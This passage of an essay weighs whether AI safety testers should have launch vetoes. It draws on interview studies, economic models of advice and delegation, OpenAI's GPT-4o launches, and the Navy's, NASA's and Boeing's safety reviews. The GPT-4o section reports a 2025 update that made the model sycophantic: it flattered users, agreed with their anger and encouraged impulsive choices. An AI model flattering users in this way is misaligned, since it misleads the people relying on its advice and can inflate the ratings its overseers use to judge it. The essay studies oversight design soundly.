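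People can still ignore a result that a tool shows them. One participant said of the fairness figures that "getting it included is one thing, having people take action on it is another." Similarly, in the bank study, managers can listen to their risk staff and still make bad loans. Using the company's own measures also has a drawback. An engineer wanted to promote local civic content on a social media platform, but the product team resisted because such a small share of content wouldn't advance its main goals. Ahlawat and colleagues call the result "minimum viable ethics", meaning a narrow set of improvements that happen to suit the business or the law.

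Advisers do better if they bring a fix. Fixing a problem, unlike measuring it, can delay a launch or remove a feature. Product teams under pressure tend to choose a quick patch, which can go wrong. One company added a blocklist before public demonstrations of a new product and broke some of its other systems. Shah advises outside researchers to bring a solution or a test, check how much computing and delay the solution would add, and use the simplest method that works. He finds that a monitor one team can install is much easier to adopt than a change that involves several teams.

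Heron's testers should therefore go to the product manager with a filter they have already tried on ordinary biologists' questions. Suppose it catches nearly all the dangerous requests and wrongly refuses one legitimate question in fifty. The executives can then compare two launches on the same date, one with the filter and one without, which is much easier to discuss than whether to wait. This helps only if the filter is good enough, and testers who want to seem useful may be tempted to say it is even if it isn't.

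### Formal reviews and the demand for a veto

Some of the companies in the Ahlawat study required an ethics review before release, alongside their checks for privacy, security and accessibility. One participant's team spent its time "banging on virtual doors" to get product teams to take part in voluntary reviews, until leaders made the reviews compulsory. Product teams then knew a review was coming and had to think about possible harms in advance. Named people approved each stage of a release, and senior leaders read the documents closely enough to question data that looked cherry-picked. Reviewers insisted on essential changes before the release and let teams make changes that took longer afterward.

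Ahlawat and colleagues concluded that these processes gave ethics staff more power in negotiations. A few of Ali and colleagues' interviewees described a similar system, which they mostly liked, in which every project began with an impact assessment and a committee had to approve the sensitive ones. Reviewers still don't have a full veto, because executives can overrule them, but an executive has to do so knowingly. Without a review, a product manager might never ask them.

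Even a formal process can leave advisers with very little influence. An applied scientist at a company with well-defined guidelines and release procedures joined a major launch three months before the release date. The scientist summed up the instructions as "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think. Do your best." On one generative AI product, the scientist's team wanted to restrict some sensitive uses because of the potential for misuse. The product team refused because it saw those uses as an exciting feature to sell, but it followed the advice on other parts of the system.

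Yet this scientist thought product managers should make the final decision, because they also have to make the model useful and affordable, and said that "ultimately this is the right way for it to be done." Several other participants also seemed content to provide information and leave the trade-offs to someone else. So Shah's view isn't limited to senior people with good access to executives, and some people who share it have had their advice ignored.

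Many participants found that the best way to move a reluctant product team was to cite the law. One explained that if a single lawyer says regulation requires a change, it "will override any amount of executive disgruntlement and disagreement." So in practice these companies already let some employees stop a product, and the ethics staff relied on that power when they could. Where there was no legal risk and fairness would clearly hurt the product, a manager who worked on fairness saw "virtually no way to get that work on the road today."

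Some people who work on responsible AI want a veto. For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2021), Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations in late 2019. Fourteen worked only on responsible AI, and 11 volunteered on top of their official jobs. Most said their employers acted only under pressure from journalists or regulators. Some got attention in meetings by asking what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, found out about a problem. When they imagined a better future, most wanted companies to require a responsible-AI review before releasing new features.

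The call for a veto came from a separate workshop that Rakova and colleagues held at a machine-learning conference. People from companies, universities, government and civil society split into 13 groups of four to six and discussed a fictional AI company. Several groups wanted to give veto power to people at many levels, from individual employees with whistleblower protection to internal committees, investors and board members. They also wanted nobody to be able to overrule a decision to stop.

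This is weak evidence that a veto would work. The participants had chosen to attend, had just heard a presentation about how badly companies handle these issues, and didn't have to run the invented company afterwards. They were also thinking mainly about whether to use AI for a problem at all. A company loses far less by stopping a project at that point than by stopping Heron, a finished model that customers are waiting for. And if anyone from a junior employee to an investor could end a project for good, one mistaken objection could kill a harmless product.

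All three studies, including the interviews by Ali and colleagues, mostly give the advisers' side and predate the leading companies' frontier safety policies. None checked whether the rejected advice was right. Two later launches at OpenAI give a better idea of what happens to advice at a company that builds the most capable models.

### The testing of GPT-4o in May 2024

OpenAI launched its GPT-4o model on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. The *Washington Post* reported in July that OpenAI's Preparedness team had about a week to test the model for catastrophic risks. Staff were invited to a launch party before the testers knew whether the model was safe to release. A member of the team told the newspaper that a week had been enough to complete the tests, but that the schedule had been squeezed and OpenAI was rethinking its approach. The company denied cutting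 corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful.

In September, the *Wall Street Journal* added that safety staff had worked 20-hour days and had no time to double-check their results. Their first analysis, based on incomplete data, suggested that the model was safe enough. After the launch, further analysis showed that the model exceeded OpenAI's internal standard for persuasion.

A slower process might not have stopped the launch. OpenAI's system card, published in August, rated GPT-4o's persuasiveness as just above the threshold for medium risk, and the framework at the time allowed the company to release a medium-risk model. But the executives didn't know this when they launched. The testers gave them an answer by the deadline, but it was less reliable because of the time limit.

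Shah describes this problem with tests that have to finish before a launch. A veto would have helped only if its holder had been willing to say that a week was too short to know. An advisory team could have said the same, but doing so with the party already planned would have taken a lot of nerve. In August 2026, by contrast, OpenAI slowed its work on GPT-6 Astra because it couldn't rule out a dangerous capability.

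### The withdrawn GPT-4o update of April 2025

A year after the first launch, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o sycophantic. The model flattered users, agreed with their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. A week later, OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* that it had, among other changes, begun training the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This seems to have weakened the training that had limited flattery.

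Before OpenAI released the update, the automated tests looked good, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers who talk with each new version felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, so the testers had no score to weigh against the good results. OpenAI considered holding the update back because of their unease but released it, and later called this the wrong decision.

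According to OpenAI, nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during the hands-on testing. But Kashmir Hill and Jennifer Valentino-DeVries reported in the *New York Times* in November 2025 that the warning had been more specific, and that the team responsible for the model's manner had found the update too eager to flatter people and keep them talking. If so, the executives had a fairly good description of the fault before they released the update.

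The testers spoke up before the launch, the people who could act on their advice heard it, and OpenAI could easily have kept the old version running. But the testers had no number to support their concern. The numbers in favor of launching were also misleading, because people tend to like being flattered, so the fault itself could raise user ratings. Advisers who translate their concerns into the measures a company already uses will have trouble with any fault that improves those measures.

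OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. It changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. The company could reverse this mistake quickly, although by then the update had reached a great many people, some of whom used ChatGPT for personal advice. If the model had given someone a working recipe for a weapon, OpenAI couldn't have taken it back.

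Afterwards, OpenAI changed its launch rules. Testers still didn't get a veto, but the company said it would treat problems such as deception, unreliability and an unsuitable personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence was a tester's judgement and the A/B results looked good. It also promised to approve a model's behaviour explicitly before each launch, build tests for sycophancy, and let volunteers try some versions early.

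OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra over its behaviour, which is the kind of decision the 2025 rules call for. OpenAI hasn't said whether it based that decision on a test score or on the testers' judgement.

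## What economic models say about authority and advice

An executive who hears a warning has to decide how far to believe it. Economists have studied this problem for decades by specifying what an adviser and a boss each want and know, then calculating how the two would behave. They had loan officers, traders and division managers in mind, and their calculations can't settle whether Heron's testers should have a veto. But they can help identify which facts about a company would favour a veto and which would favour an advisory role. Heron's product chief, who decides when it launches, can stand in for the boss.

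### Why cautious advisers sound vague

Suppose Heron's testers know exactly how long to delay the launch, somewhere between zero and ten weeks, and the product chief has no idea. The right delay is the one the chief would choose with the testers' knowledge. The testers are more cautious and always want half a week more, and the chief knows this. If they could report any number, they would add half a week to the truth. The chief would expect that and subtract it, so they would add more, and soon nobody could rely on the numbers.

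*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows how much information the adviser can still convey. The adviser reports only which of several ranges the truth lies in. In this example there can be three: less than 1.3 weeks, 1.3 to 4.7 weeks, and more than 4.7 weeks. The chief picks the middle of the reported range, so Heron waits about 0.7, 3 or 7.3 weeks. Testers who know the right wait is four weeks would like four and a half. Reporting the middle range gets them three weeks, and exaggerating would get them 7.3, which is further from four and a half, so they tell the truth.

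The top range is the widest, so a cautious team can be fairly precise about a model that is nearly ready but can't convey whether a problem needs five weeks or ten. If the testers want two extra weeks, they have only two usable messages, "less than one week" and "more than that". If they want three extra weeks, the chief learns nothing from them and waits five weeks whatever they report.

To put this generally, let the truth be equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and let b be the gap between what the adviser and the boss want. Half a week out of ten makes b equal to 0.05. The boss's loss is the squared distance between the decision and the boss's own ideal. The number of usable messages is the largest whole number N for which 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1, and the boss's average loss is

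1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3.

The first term is the loss there would be if the N ranges were equally wide, and the second is the extra loss because their widths differ. When b = 0.05, three messages work because 2 × 3 × 2 × 0.05 = 0.6, which is below 1, but four don't because 2 × 4 × 3 × 0.05 = 1.2.

Executives learn more from safety advisers who think as they do, so they have a respectable reason to appoint such advisers, apart from wanting to avoid refusals.

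The calculation covers a single decision, though, and an AI company may launch several models a year. *A Theory of Advocates* considers a biased adviser who is consulted on a series of decisions. After each one, the decision-maker learns something about how accurate the advice was, so the adviser has less to gain from distorting it. That should help Heron's testers when people can check their forecasts, such as how often users will get past a filter in the first month. It helps much less with warnings about a catastrophe, which events rarely confirm or refute.

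### Handing the decision to the safety team

Since advice loses so much information, the chief could let the testers choose the date. They would use everything they know but always wait too long by b, a loss of b² for the chief. In *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, Dessein (2002) found that a boss does better by handing over the decision than by asking for advice, unless the conflict is large relative to the boss's uncertainty.

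| Gap between testers and chief | Usable messages | Chief's loss with advice | Chief's loss if the testers decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half a week (b = 0.05) | 3 | 0.016 | 0.0025 |
| Two weeks (b = 0.2) | 2 | 0.061 | 0.04 |
| Three weeks (b = 0.3) | 1 | 0.083 | 0.09 |

The chief does better to let the testers decide when the gap is less than about 2.9 weeks, and to keep the decision when it is larger. That is a surprisingly strong case for delegating, because even a chief who disagrees with the testers by two weeks out of ten would lose less by accepting their date than by hearing their advice and then choosing the date.

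All these losses are the chief's own. If outsiders would bear most of the harm from Heron, the wait that is best for them may be closer to the one the testers want. If the two are identical, the public loses nothing when the testers decide. When the testers only advise, the public's loss is the chief's loss under advice plus b², or about 0.17 when the gap is three weeks. So executives have the least reason to hand over the decision when the public would gain most from it. This supports having a board or a regulator assign the power to stop a launch, unless the testers are much more cautious than the public would want.

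A veto gives the testers less than full control. Suppose both sides know the right wait, the testers want two weeks more than the chief, and Heron waits the full ten weeks if the testers refuse to sign. If the chief proposes four weeks, the testers would prefer six, but they sign because refusing would mean ten. If the chief proposes seven, the testers want nine and would refuse, because ten is closer to nine than seven is. The chief has to offer eight to get their signature. With full control, the testers would have chosen six weeks in the milder case and nine in the more serious one. The veto leaves the first wait at four weeks and lengthens the second from seven to eight.

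Dessein also found that bosses who delegate a decision usually do worse if they keep a veto over it, unless the conflict is extreme. The veto in that result belongs to the boss, so the result isn't evidence against a safety veto. *Delegation versus Veto in organizational games of strategic communication* (Marino, 2007) is a closer match if the product team is treated as the well-informed subordinate and the safety reviewer as the superior who can refuse. In that model, a veto beats delegation at any feasible level of conflict if it makes the subordinate drop poor proposals that would otherwise have gone ahead, and if such proposals are common enough. Most of the benefit of a safety veto might therefore come from poor proposals that the product team drops before anyone uses the veto.

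Launch decisions are often closer to yes or no than to a choice of dates. For such decisions, *Accept or Reject?* (Garfagnini, Ottaviani and Norman Sørensen, 2014) found that a boss with no information of their own gets the same result from taking advice as from delegating, provided the adviser's bias is small. The boss follows the recommendation because it is right often enough. If the bias is so large that the boss would ignore the advice, delegating is worse than keeping the decision. The adviser in the model leans towards approval, as a loan officer does, but the same reasoning applies in reverse to a safety team that leans towards refusal. So if the team is mildly cautious and the executive knows little about biosecurity, giving the team formal power might change very little.

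Garfagnini and colleagues also examined a rule that requires both people to approve. Each approval then matters only if the other person approves too, so the adviser has less reason to be careful about giving it. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, who decide on launches together, could each come to rely on the other in this way.

Dessein's comparison also assumes that the chief knows how cautious the testers are, which is doubtful in an AI company. Two people with the same title on a safety team may disagree widely about how likely a catastrophe is, and a new head of testing has no record to judge by. If the testers are equally likely to want half a week or four and a half weeks more than the chief, the chief's average loss from letting them decide is about 0.10, which is larger than the loss from ignoring them. Garfagnini and colleagues cite work by Ottaviani that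 found advice better than delegation when the boss is uncertain about the adviser's bias.

Another reason to be careful with Dessein's result is that testers choose what to test. In a model by Deimen and Szalay (2017), an expert who will make the decision gathers the information that matters to the expert. An expert who has to persuade someone else knows that the listener will discount one-sided findings, and so in some cases gathers information that is equally useful to both. In those cases, advice works better than delegation. With full control, Heron's testers might study only whether the model is dangerous, but if they had to convince the product chief, they would also have a reason to find out how many legitimate biologists a filter would turn away.

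### Overrides and the effort to find things out

The models so far assume that the testers already have their information or can get it easily. In practice someone has to recruit volunteers, design a trial and grade the results, and people are less willing to do this if they expect the chief to ignore them.

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A boss who knows little about a proposal tends to approve it for fear of picking something worse, so a subordinate with no formal power may end up making the decision. This is more likely when the decision is urgent. Urgency helps a safety team if the boss is considering its proposal, but three weeks before Heron's launch the proposal is probably the product manager's.

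In their model, the subordinate's effort determines e, the chance of finding out what the organisation needs to know. The boss may also investigate, and E is the chance that the boss reaches an independent view and acts on it. If the subordinate gains v from getting a recommendation through, it is worth working harder until

(1 − E)v = the cost of a little more effort.

A higher E makes the left side smaller, so the subordinate puts in less effort. Suppose v is 1 and effort costs e²/2, which makes e equal to 1 − E. If Heron's chief forms an independent view of 20% of launches, the testers understand 80% of them, and the chance that somebody at the company understands a given launch is 84%. If the chief works harder and forms an independent view of 50%, the testers understand only 50%, and the chance that anybody understands a given launch falls to 75%.

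Giving the testers the final say would change the left side to (1 − βE)v, where β is the share of v they can expect when the chief's preferred plan goes ahead. If β is one half and the chief still forms a view on half the launches, the testers would fully understand 75% of them. Extra supervision discourages effort when the subordinate's job is to discover something new, as it is in most dangerous-capability testing. Aghion and Tirole point out that it has the opposite effect when everyone knows in advance what counts as wrong, as with embezzlement.

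A company can't measure this damage by counting overrides because, as Aghion and Tirole note, subordinates may not make a proposal they know will be rejected. A year with no overrides could mean that the chief followed every recommendation, or that the testers had given up recommending delays.

The argument also poses a problem for people who favour a veto. If the safety reviewer has the final say, the engineers who built Heron become the subordinates, and what they tell the reviewer can help the reviewer overrule them. In Aghion and Tirole's model, subordinates share early information with a boss only if β is greater than e. Engineers who have a 60% chance of finding a workable plan themselves (e = 0.6) will share information if they expect to keep 80% of what they want when the reviewer decides (β = 0.8), but not if they expect to keep only 30%. Aghion and Tirole interpret β as the subordinate's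 trust in the boss, so whether a veto makes engineers guarded depends on how much they expect the reviewer to consider what they need.

The main calculation leaves out reputations, which people in an AI company certainly have, since the same chief and testers meet at every launch. A chief can become known for "intervening only when justified", which would preserve the testers' motivation. But Aghion and Tirole expect such a chief to give way on matters the chief cares little about and to keep overruling people on important ones. The chief at Heron's developer could accept every objection to a minor feature and still reject the objection to the flagship model. The testers would soon learn that hard work on the flagship model was wasted. The calculation also assumes that testers work only to get their way, but some would run a biology trial because they wanted to know the answer.

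Aghion and Tirole describe an intermediate arrangement, contingent delegation, in which subordinates act without asking and the boss can reverse the action afterwards, but only with some difficulty. The boss therefore steps in only when the disagreement is important. OpenAI's August 2026 rule works roughly this way, since staff should pause a training run after an unexplained security alert and leadership can restart it. If leaders can restart the run without difficulty, however, they have given up very little control.

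### One neutral investigator or two opposed ones

Vague messages are a problem when the listener can't check what the adviser reports. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* divides most of the research on direct communication into studies of this case and studies of cases where people can withhold evidence but can't fake it. In the second case, open opposition between investigators can be useful.

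Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, asked why courts use a prosecutor and a defence lawyer instead of having one investigator cover both sides. *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) sets out their reasoning. An organisation often can't write a contract that pays for good evidence, because nobody can define good evidence in advance, so it bases rewards on the decision instead. If an investigator finds evidence both for and against a change, the two cancel out and the original plan stays in place, so the investigator is rewarded exactly like one who found nothing.

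Suppose Heron's developer can delay the launch, widen it or keep to its plan. Searching for evidence for a delay takes one unit of effort and succeeds a quarter of the time, and the same is true of searching for evidence for a wider release. If one investigator is responsible for both searches, the company pays them a reward when the plan changes in either direction. One search changes the plan 25% of the time. A second raises this to only 37.5%, because the investigator sometimes finds evidence for both changes, which cancels out. The reward has to be 8 units to make the second search worthwhile, so the company pays 3 units on average for 2 units of effort.

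Suppose a safety team looks only for reasons to delay and a product team looks only for reasons to widen the release. Each team earns a reward if it finds something and the other doesn't, which happens 18.75% of the time. A reward of about 5.3 units is enough to make each team search, and the company pays 2 units on average across both teams. In general, if a search costs K and succeeds with probability x, the reward must be at least K/[x(1 − 2x)] for a neutral investigator and K/[x(1 − x)] for each advocate. If a search succeeds at least half the time, no reward of this kind will make a neutral investigator search for reasons on both sides.

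A single team asked for a "balanced assessment" of a launch has little reason to keep looking once it has found evidence that will affect the decision.

Advocates have an incentive to conceal evidence. A safety team that finds evidence that Heron is harmless has no reason to mention it, and a product team has no reason to mention an alarming result. Beniers and colleagues assume this doesn't happen, but *Opinions as Incentives* (Che and Kartik, 2009) allows for it. The paper models an adviser who wants the same outcome as the boss but starts with a different opinion about the facts, which probably describes many safety researchers better than a conflict of interests does. The greater the difference of opinion, the harder the adviser works to find evidence and the less of it the adviser reveals. An executive who appoints a like-minded head of safety will hear more of what that person knows,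 but that person may find less evidence.

Opposition also works badly if one side has far more resources. *Information Gatekeepers*, by Brocas, Carrillo and Palfrey, studies two adversaries who pay for public information to influence a decision-maker. When information becomes more expensive for one adversary, that adversary collects less and the other collects more. Participants in the paper's laboratory experiment behaved much as the theory predicted, with mistakes in about 15% of cases. A safety team that struggles to get computing time would be at the same disadvantage against a product team that has plenty.

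Adding more reviewers does not always help. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, found that when people lose something by disclosing evidence, they may disclose less because they expect others to do it, and the decision-maker can end up worse off with an extra source. When people lose something by concealing evidence, one person's openness can encourage the other's. This suggests making bad results easy for staff to report and hard to conceal.

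The two sides could also take turns investigating. Beniers and colleagues found that this makes investigators cheaper to motivate than when they search at the same time, because the organisation can set the second one's reward after seeing what the first has found. But taking turns either takes longer or produces less information. Heron's product team could make its case in the first week and the safety team could try to refute it in the second, but that would leave little of the three weeks for a larger trial.

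The case for advocates is weakest where the evidence can't really be verified. A prosecutor's document or a faulty part means much the same to everyone who examines it. Heron's graders, however, disagree about whether the same written plan would work, and outside testers and OpenAI's own experts formed different impressions of how dangerous GPT-6 Astra was. If a safety team known for seeking bad news presents such a result, the product chief may treat it as opinion and discount it. The company then has two biased advisers who can each send only vague messages.

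### When an independent reviewer stops working

Many companies give a reviewer the formal right to reject a proposal and rely on the reviewer's independence. Landier, Sraer and Thesmar (2009), in *Financial Risk Management*, examined how well this works on a trading floor, where a trader picks an investment and a risk manager approves or rejects it. The trader earns a bonus if the investment does well but bears none of the loss if it does badly, and so prefers riskier investments.

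Suppose a test indicates that Heron should have a limited release, and the test is right 70% of the time. The product chief can propose a limited or a wide release and gets a bonus only if the choice turns out well. Without a reviewer, the chief compares 0.7 times the bonus for a limited release with 0.3 times the bonus for a wide one, and will choose the wide release if its bonus is more than 2.3 times as large. A reviewer who gains equally from either plan if it succeeds would approve the limited release 70% of the time and the wide one 30% of the time. With that reviewer, the chief multiplies the bonuses by 0.49 and 0.09 instead, and will propose the wide release only if its bonus is more than 5.4 times as large.

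In the general version, the chief chooses the plan that fits the test if

μ × F(μh₂) × g₂ > (1 − μ) × F((1 − μ)h₁) × g₁.

Here μ is the reliability of the test, g₂ and g₁ are the chief's rewards for a successful limited or wide release, and h₂ and h₁ are the reviewer's rewards for the same outcomes. F gives the chance that the reviewer's expected reward exceeds the cost of approving.

The reviewer's dissent is useful if the reviewer has no special interest in the wide release and the chief expects a refusal, even if the reviewer knows no more than the chief and cares no more about safety. The chief drops the bad proposal in advance, so nobody has to voice the dissent.

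This protection is fragile, however. If a successful wide release is worth twice as much to the reviewer as a limited one, the chief will propose it once it is worth 2.7 times as much to the chief, so most of the benefit of having a reviewer is lost. That should worry AI companies that pay safety staff in shares, since staff with valuable shares gain from a successful launch whoever they report to. If the test is right only 55% of the time, even a reviewer with no stake in the wide release fails once that release is worth 1.5 times as much to the chief. Larger bonuses for growth, or a product with a larger upside, also push the chief past these limits.

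Career prospects can do the same damage as shares. Landier and colleagues show that a trader with enough to gain can win over a risk manager by promising them a better job, and they cite an inquiry at the bank Société Générale that found collusion between a rogue trader and a member of the bank's control staff. At Heron's developer, the equivalent would be a reviewer who hopes to move into product management.

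Their remedy is to make it harder to approve a plan that contradicts the test. Heron's developer could require a second trial and a written justification for any release wider than the results support. In their model, making approval hard enough always restores the right choice, but the method becomes less effective when the information is poor. They also assume that the trader and the risk manager see the same signal and know how reliable it is. In an AI company, safety staff often produce the signal themselves, and product staff can dispute both the result and the test.

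Competition may lead a company to abandon even a well-designed review. In Bouvard and Lee's *Risk Management Failures* (2016), financial firms race to reach trading opportunities, and time pressure makes careful risk management more expensive. When one firm drops its checks, the others have less time for theirs, so each firm can have good reasons to drop them even though all would be better off if none did. Heron's developer has a rival with its own launch date, and changing who reports to whom or who holds the veto at one company will not slow the other down.

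## Independent technical authority in submarines, spaceflight and aircraft

Independent review is hard to sustain when bonuses grow or an organization is trying to keep up with a rival. The US Navy has kept a strict review for its submarines since 1963, even when orders fell from five boats a year to one every two years. It relies on a technical authority, an office that owns the safety requirements and must approve any exception to them. NASA had no independent office of this kind when it lost two shuttle crews. Of the three, Boeing is most like an AI company with a safety veto, because it pays the salaries of some employees who have legal power to approve or reject its aircraft.

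### The Navy's submarine safety programme

USS Thresher sank during a test dive on 10 April 1963, killing all 129 people aboard. The Navy concluded that a pipe joint had probably burst and sprayed seawater onto electrical equipment, which shut down the reactor, and that the crew then couldn't empty the ballast tanks fast enough to surface. During its last overhaul, workers had tested a sample of the pipe joints with ultrasound and found about one in seven substandard, but nobody tested the rest before the submarine went back to sea.

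Two months after the sinking, the Navy set up SUBSAFE, a programme meant only to keep seawater out of submarines and make sure they can recover if it gets in. The Navy restricted each submarine's depth and manoeuvres until it passed a new inspection, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), which presented SUBSAFE as a model for NASA.

NASA (2002) had already sent a team to Navy headquarters and two shipyards to see how the programme worked. The team found that the Navy separates three jobs. A programme manager gets the submarine built. The Navy's engineering office, the technical authority, sets the requirements for its hull, pipes and valves. A compliance office checks that everyone has followed them, and it reports to the head of the Navy through a different chain of command from the managers of new submarines. In *Engineering a Safer World*, the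 safety engineer Nancy Leveson (2011) calls this a separation of powers, in which the programme manager can choose only among options the technical authority finds acceptable.

Suppose a shipyard finds that the metal in a valve doesn't match the specification, and that replacing the valve would take three weeks. The yard has to send a formal request to the technical authority, whose engineers, not the programme manager, decide whether the valve is good enough. The authority lets some yards settle minor cases themselves, within written limits. If the manager wants to change the requirement, both the technical authority and the compliance office have to agree. Any exception goes into the submarine's permanent records.

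Those records matter because SUBSAFE requires "objective quality evidence", meaning verifiable statements of fact, such as weld records and test results. An experienced welder's assurance that a joint is sound doesn't count. Auditors visit every organisation that does SUBSAFE work, including Navy headquarters, to check its methods. They also audit each new submarine, finishing four to six weeks before the crew rehearses operations at the dock. The yard has to resolve certain findings before that rehearsal can start. After a long overhaul, seven parties have to agree to the rehearsal, including the ship, the shipyard, the programme manager and the compliance office.

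Even in this very strict system, the person responsible for delivery approves the product. The executive in charge of submarine programmes makes the final decision on a new submarine, after consulting the technical authority and the compliance office. But the executive can't lower the standard or approve the submarine without the evidence, and so has much less to override.

The Navy combines this power with a fairly collaborative approach. Its engineering and compliance offices supply experts to the programme managers, and senior managers and designers routinely go to sea on a new submarine's trials. At the Portsmouth shipyard, staff hold about 140 reviews of non-nuclear mistakes a year. Managers can't use the results to discipline a worker, though a worker who hides a mistake can be punished. In annual training, staff listen to a recording of a submarine's hull collapsing. NASA's account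 may be flattering, since the Navy hosted the visits and suggested changes to the text, but it is specific about the rules.

Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat, or one every three years. The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* gives a similar rate of one every two to three years. Since 1963 the Navy has lost one, USS Scorpion in 1968, which had not yet received its full SUBSAFE modifications. At the old rate it would have lost about 21, so luck can't explain the difference. Better designs must explain part of it, because many of the early losses were primitive diesel boats. But modern technology alone wasn't enough, since the Soviet and Russian navies lost several nuclear submarines over the same decades. SUBSAFE also covers only flooding and recovery from it, and not hazards such as the fire that killed three of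 the crew of USS Bonefish in 1988.

The programme takes a good deal of time and gives contractors no latitude in how they meet its requirements. Before a submarine arrives for an overhaul, planners have to write and approve instructions for all of the first 60 days' work. A new submarine is typically delivered three months after the dockside rehearsal begins. The Navy also has to keep people who understand the requirements, and around 2000 it hired more young engineers than it needed so that older ones could train them before retiring.

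Even so, standards slipped. The Navy created its compliance office only in 1985, to audit submarines before their sea trials, and in 1986 it began a senior review because shipyard incidents suggested that people were losing focus on safety.

Putting projects and safety under one director has also worked. Naval Reactors, which is responsible for the Navy's nuclear propulsion, is organized this way, and by 2003 its reactors had run for more than 5,500 reactor-years without an accident. Its safety staff have an equal voice while engineers are still making design decisions, and don't impose new requirements afterwards. If nobody disagrees with a proposal, managers have to look for its weaknesses themselves. Supporters of an advisory role want a similar partnership, but the director of Naval Reactors serves for at least eight years and doesn't have to sell reactors.

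### The Challenger and Columbia accidents

On the night before the space shuttle Challenger's launch in January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made its booster rockets, recommended waiting for warmer weather. They feared that cold would stop the rubber seals in the rockets' joints from closing properly. The coldest previous launch had been at 53°F (12°C), and the forecast was below freezing. On a conference call, NASA managers criticized the evidence, which had gaps. The worst leak had occurred on the coldest flight, but there had also been a leak on one of the warmest.

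Thiokol's managers left the call to talk among themselves. One told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The managers then returned to the call and recommended launching. Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site refused to sign the approval, so an executive in Utah signed it. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven people aboard.

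Thiokol had something close to a veto that night, because NASA wanted its written approval and one NASA manager had said he wouldn't launch against its advice. But Thiokol's managers held that veto, with a plainly unhappy customer on the call, and the engineers who understood the seals could only advise them. No safety representative was on the call, and the senior NASA officials who made the final launch decision never heard about the objection.

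The Rogers Commission, which investigated the Challenger accident, recommended a safety office with direct authority across NASA and independence from its programmes. NASA created an office at headquarters but gave it no such authority, and safety staff elsewhere still depended on the programmes for money. Government auditors complained about this in 1990, but NASA didn't change the funding.

In January 2003, foam insulation struck the wing of another shuttle, Columbia, during its launch. Engineers asked for pictures of the damage, but managers refused. Columbia broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February, and another seven astronauts died.

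The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that safety staff had been largely silent during Columbia's final flight, although NASA had told the board that any employee could stop an operation at the first hint of a problem. The shuttle programme bought safety services from NASA's regional centres, so it paid the people who were supposed to check it. One official at the Johnson Space Center advised the programme on safety while also representing the centre and headquarters, and was expected to assess his own work independently.

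The programme also decided when to waive its own requirements. It had 3,233 waivers for parts whose failure could destroy the shuttle and kill the crew, and more than a third had gone ten years without review. Foam had struck shuttles so often that managers saw the strikes as a maintenance problem. During Columbia's last flight, the engineers had to prove that the shuttle was in danger without the pictures that could have shown it. They spent 40 minutes briefing colleagues on their analysis, which the mission managers then discussed for three minutes.

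Funding was probably only part of the problem. The safety staff also lacked the tools and expertise to do their own analysis, and in meetings the programme's engineers nearly always knew more than they did. If NASA had changed only who paid them, it would have been safer for them to object, but they might still have been unable to identify the problems.

The board recommended an independent engineering authority that would set technical standards, approve every waiver, decide what counted as an anomaly and verify that each shuttle was ready to launch. Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. Stephen Turcotte, a board member, said that "the programme should not be deciding its own margins", as the aviation journalist Graham Warwick reported.

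Besides the Navy's programmes, the board pointed to the Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit that independently checks US Air Force launches. Those launches had failed 2.9% of the time, compared with 14.6% for commercial ones. The rockets and customers differed, so we can't attribute the whole gap to the checks.

An internal NASA review accepted that the agency's safety and engineering organisations lacked authority and independence. By 2004 the agency had set up an engineering and safety centre to run independent tests and reviews, according to NASA (2004). Before flights resumed in July 2005, it also created an independent technical authority under its chief engineer, who gave named engineers the power to set standards and approve waivers.

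NASA replaced this arrangement in 2006. Technical authority now ran through the directors of its centres, who were still separate from the programme managers, and disputes could go up to the administrator. This kept the authority closer to the engineers who knew the hardware, but centre directors also want the work that programmes bring. Leveson and her colleagues had modelled the original authority for NASA and warned that its success could weaken it, because a run of safe flights would encourage people to move money and attention elsewhere.

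That same year, NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both voted against launching the shuttle Discovery because foam might break off again. Michael Griffin, the administrator, overruled them. He argued that the foam threatened the vehicle more than the crew, who could shelter at the space station if the shuttle was damaged. They recorded their objections on the launch certificate but didn't try to block the flight, and Discovery returned safely. The safe return doesn't prove that Griffin was right, but NASA made this decision in a much healthier way than the one on Challenger, because the objections reached the administrator and he publicly explained why he overruled them.

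### Boeing's certification staff

The US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), lets Boeing employees do much of its certification work. More than 1,000 of them approve designs, watch tests and inspect aircraft on its behalf. The law treats them as separate from Boeing while they do this work and requires them to act independently, but their salaries and careers are still at Boeing.

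In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the certification staff who responded said they had felt undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. Two crashes of Boeing's 737 Max killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. Congressional investigators found that several of these employees had known of a simulator test in which a pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to a fault in the flight-control software later involved in both crashes. None of them told the FAA. In 2020 the FAA proposed fines of $1.25 million, alleging that Boeing managers had pressured certification staff at its South Carolina factory and that some staff reported to the wrong managers.

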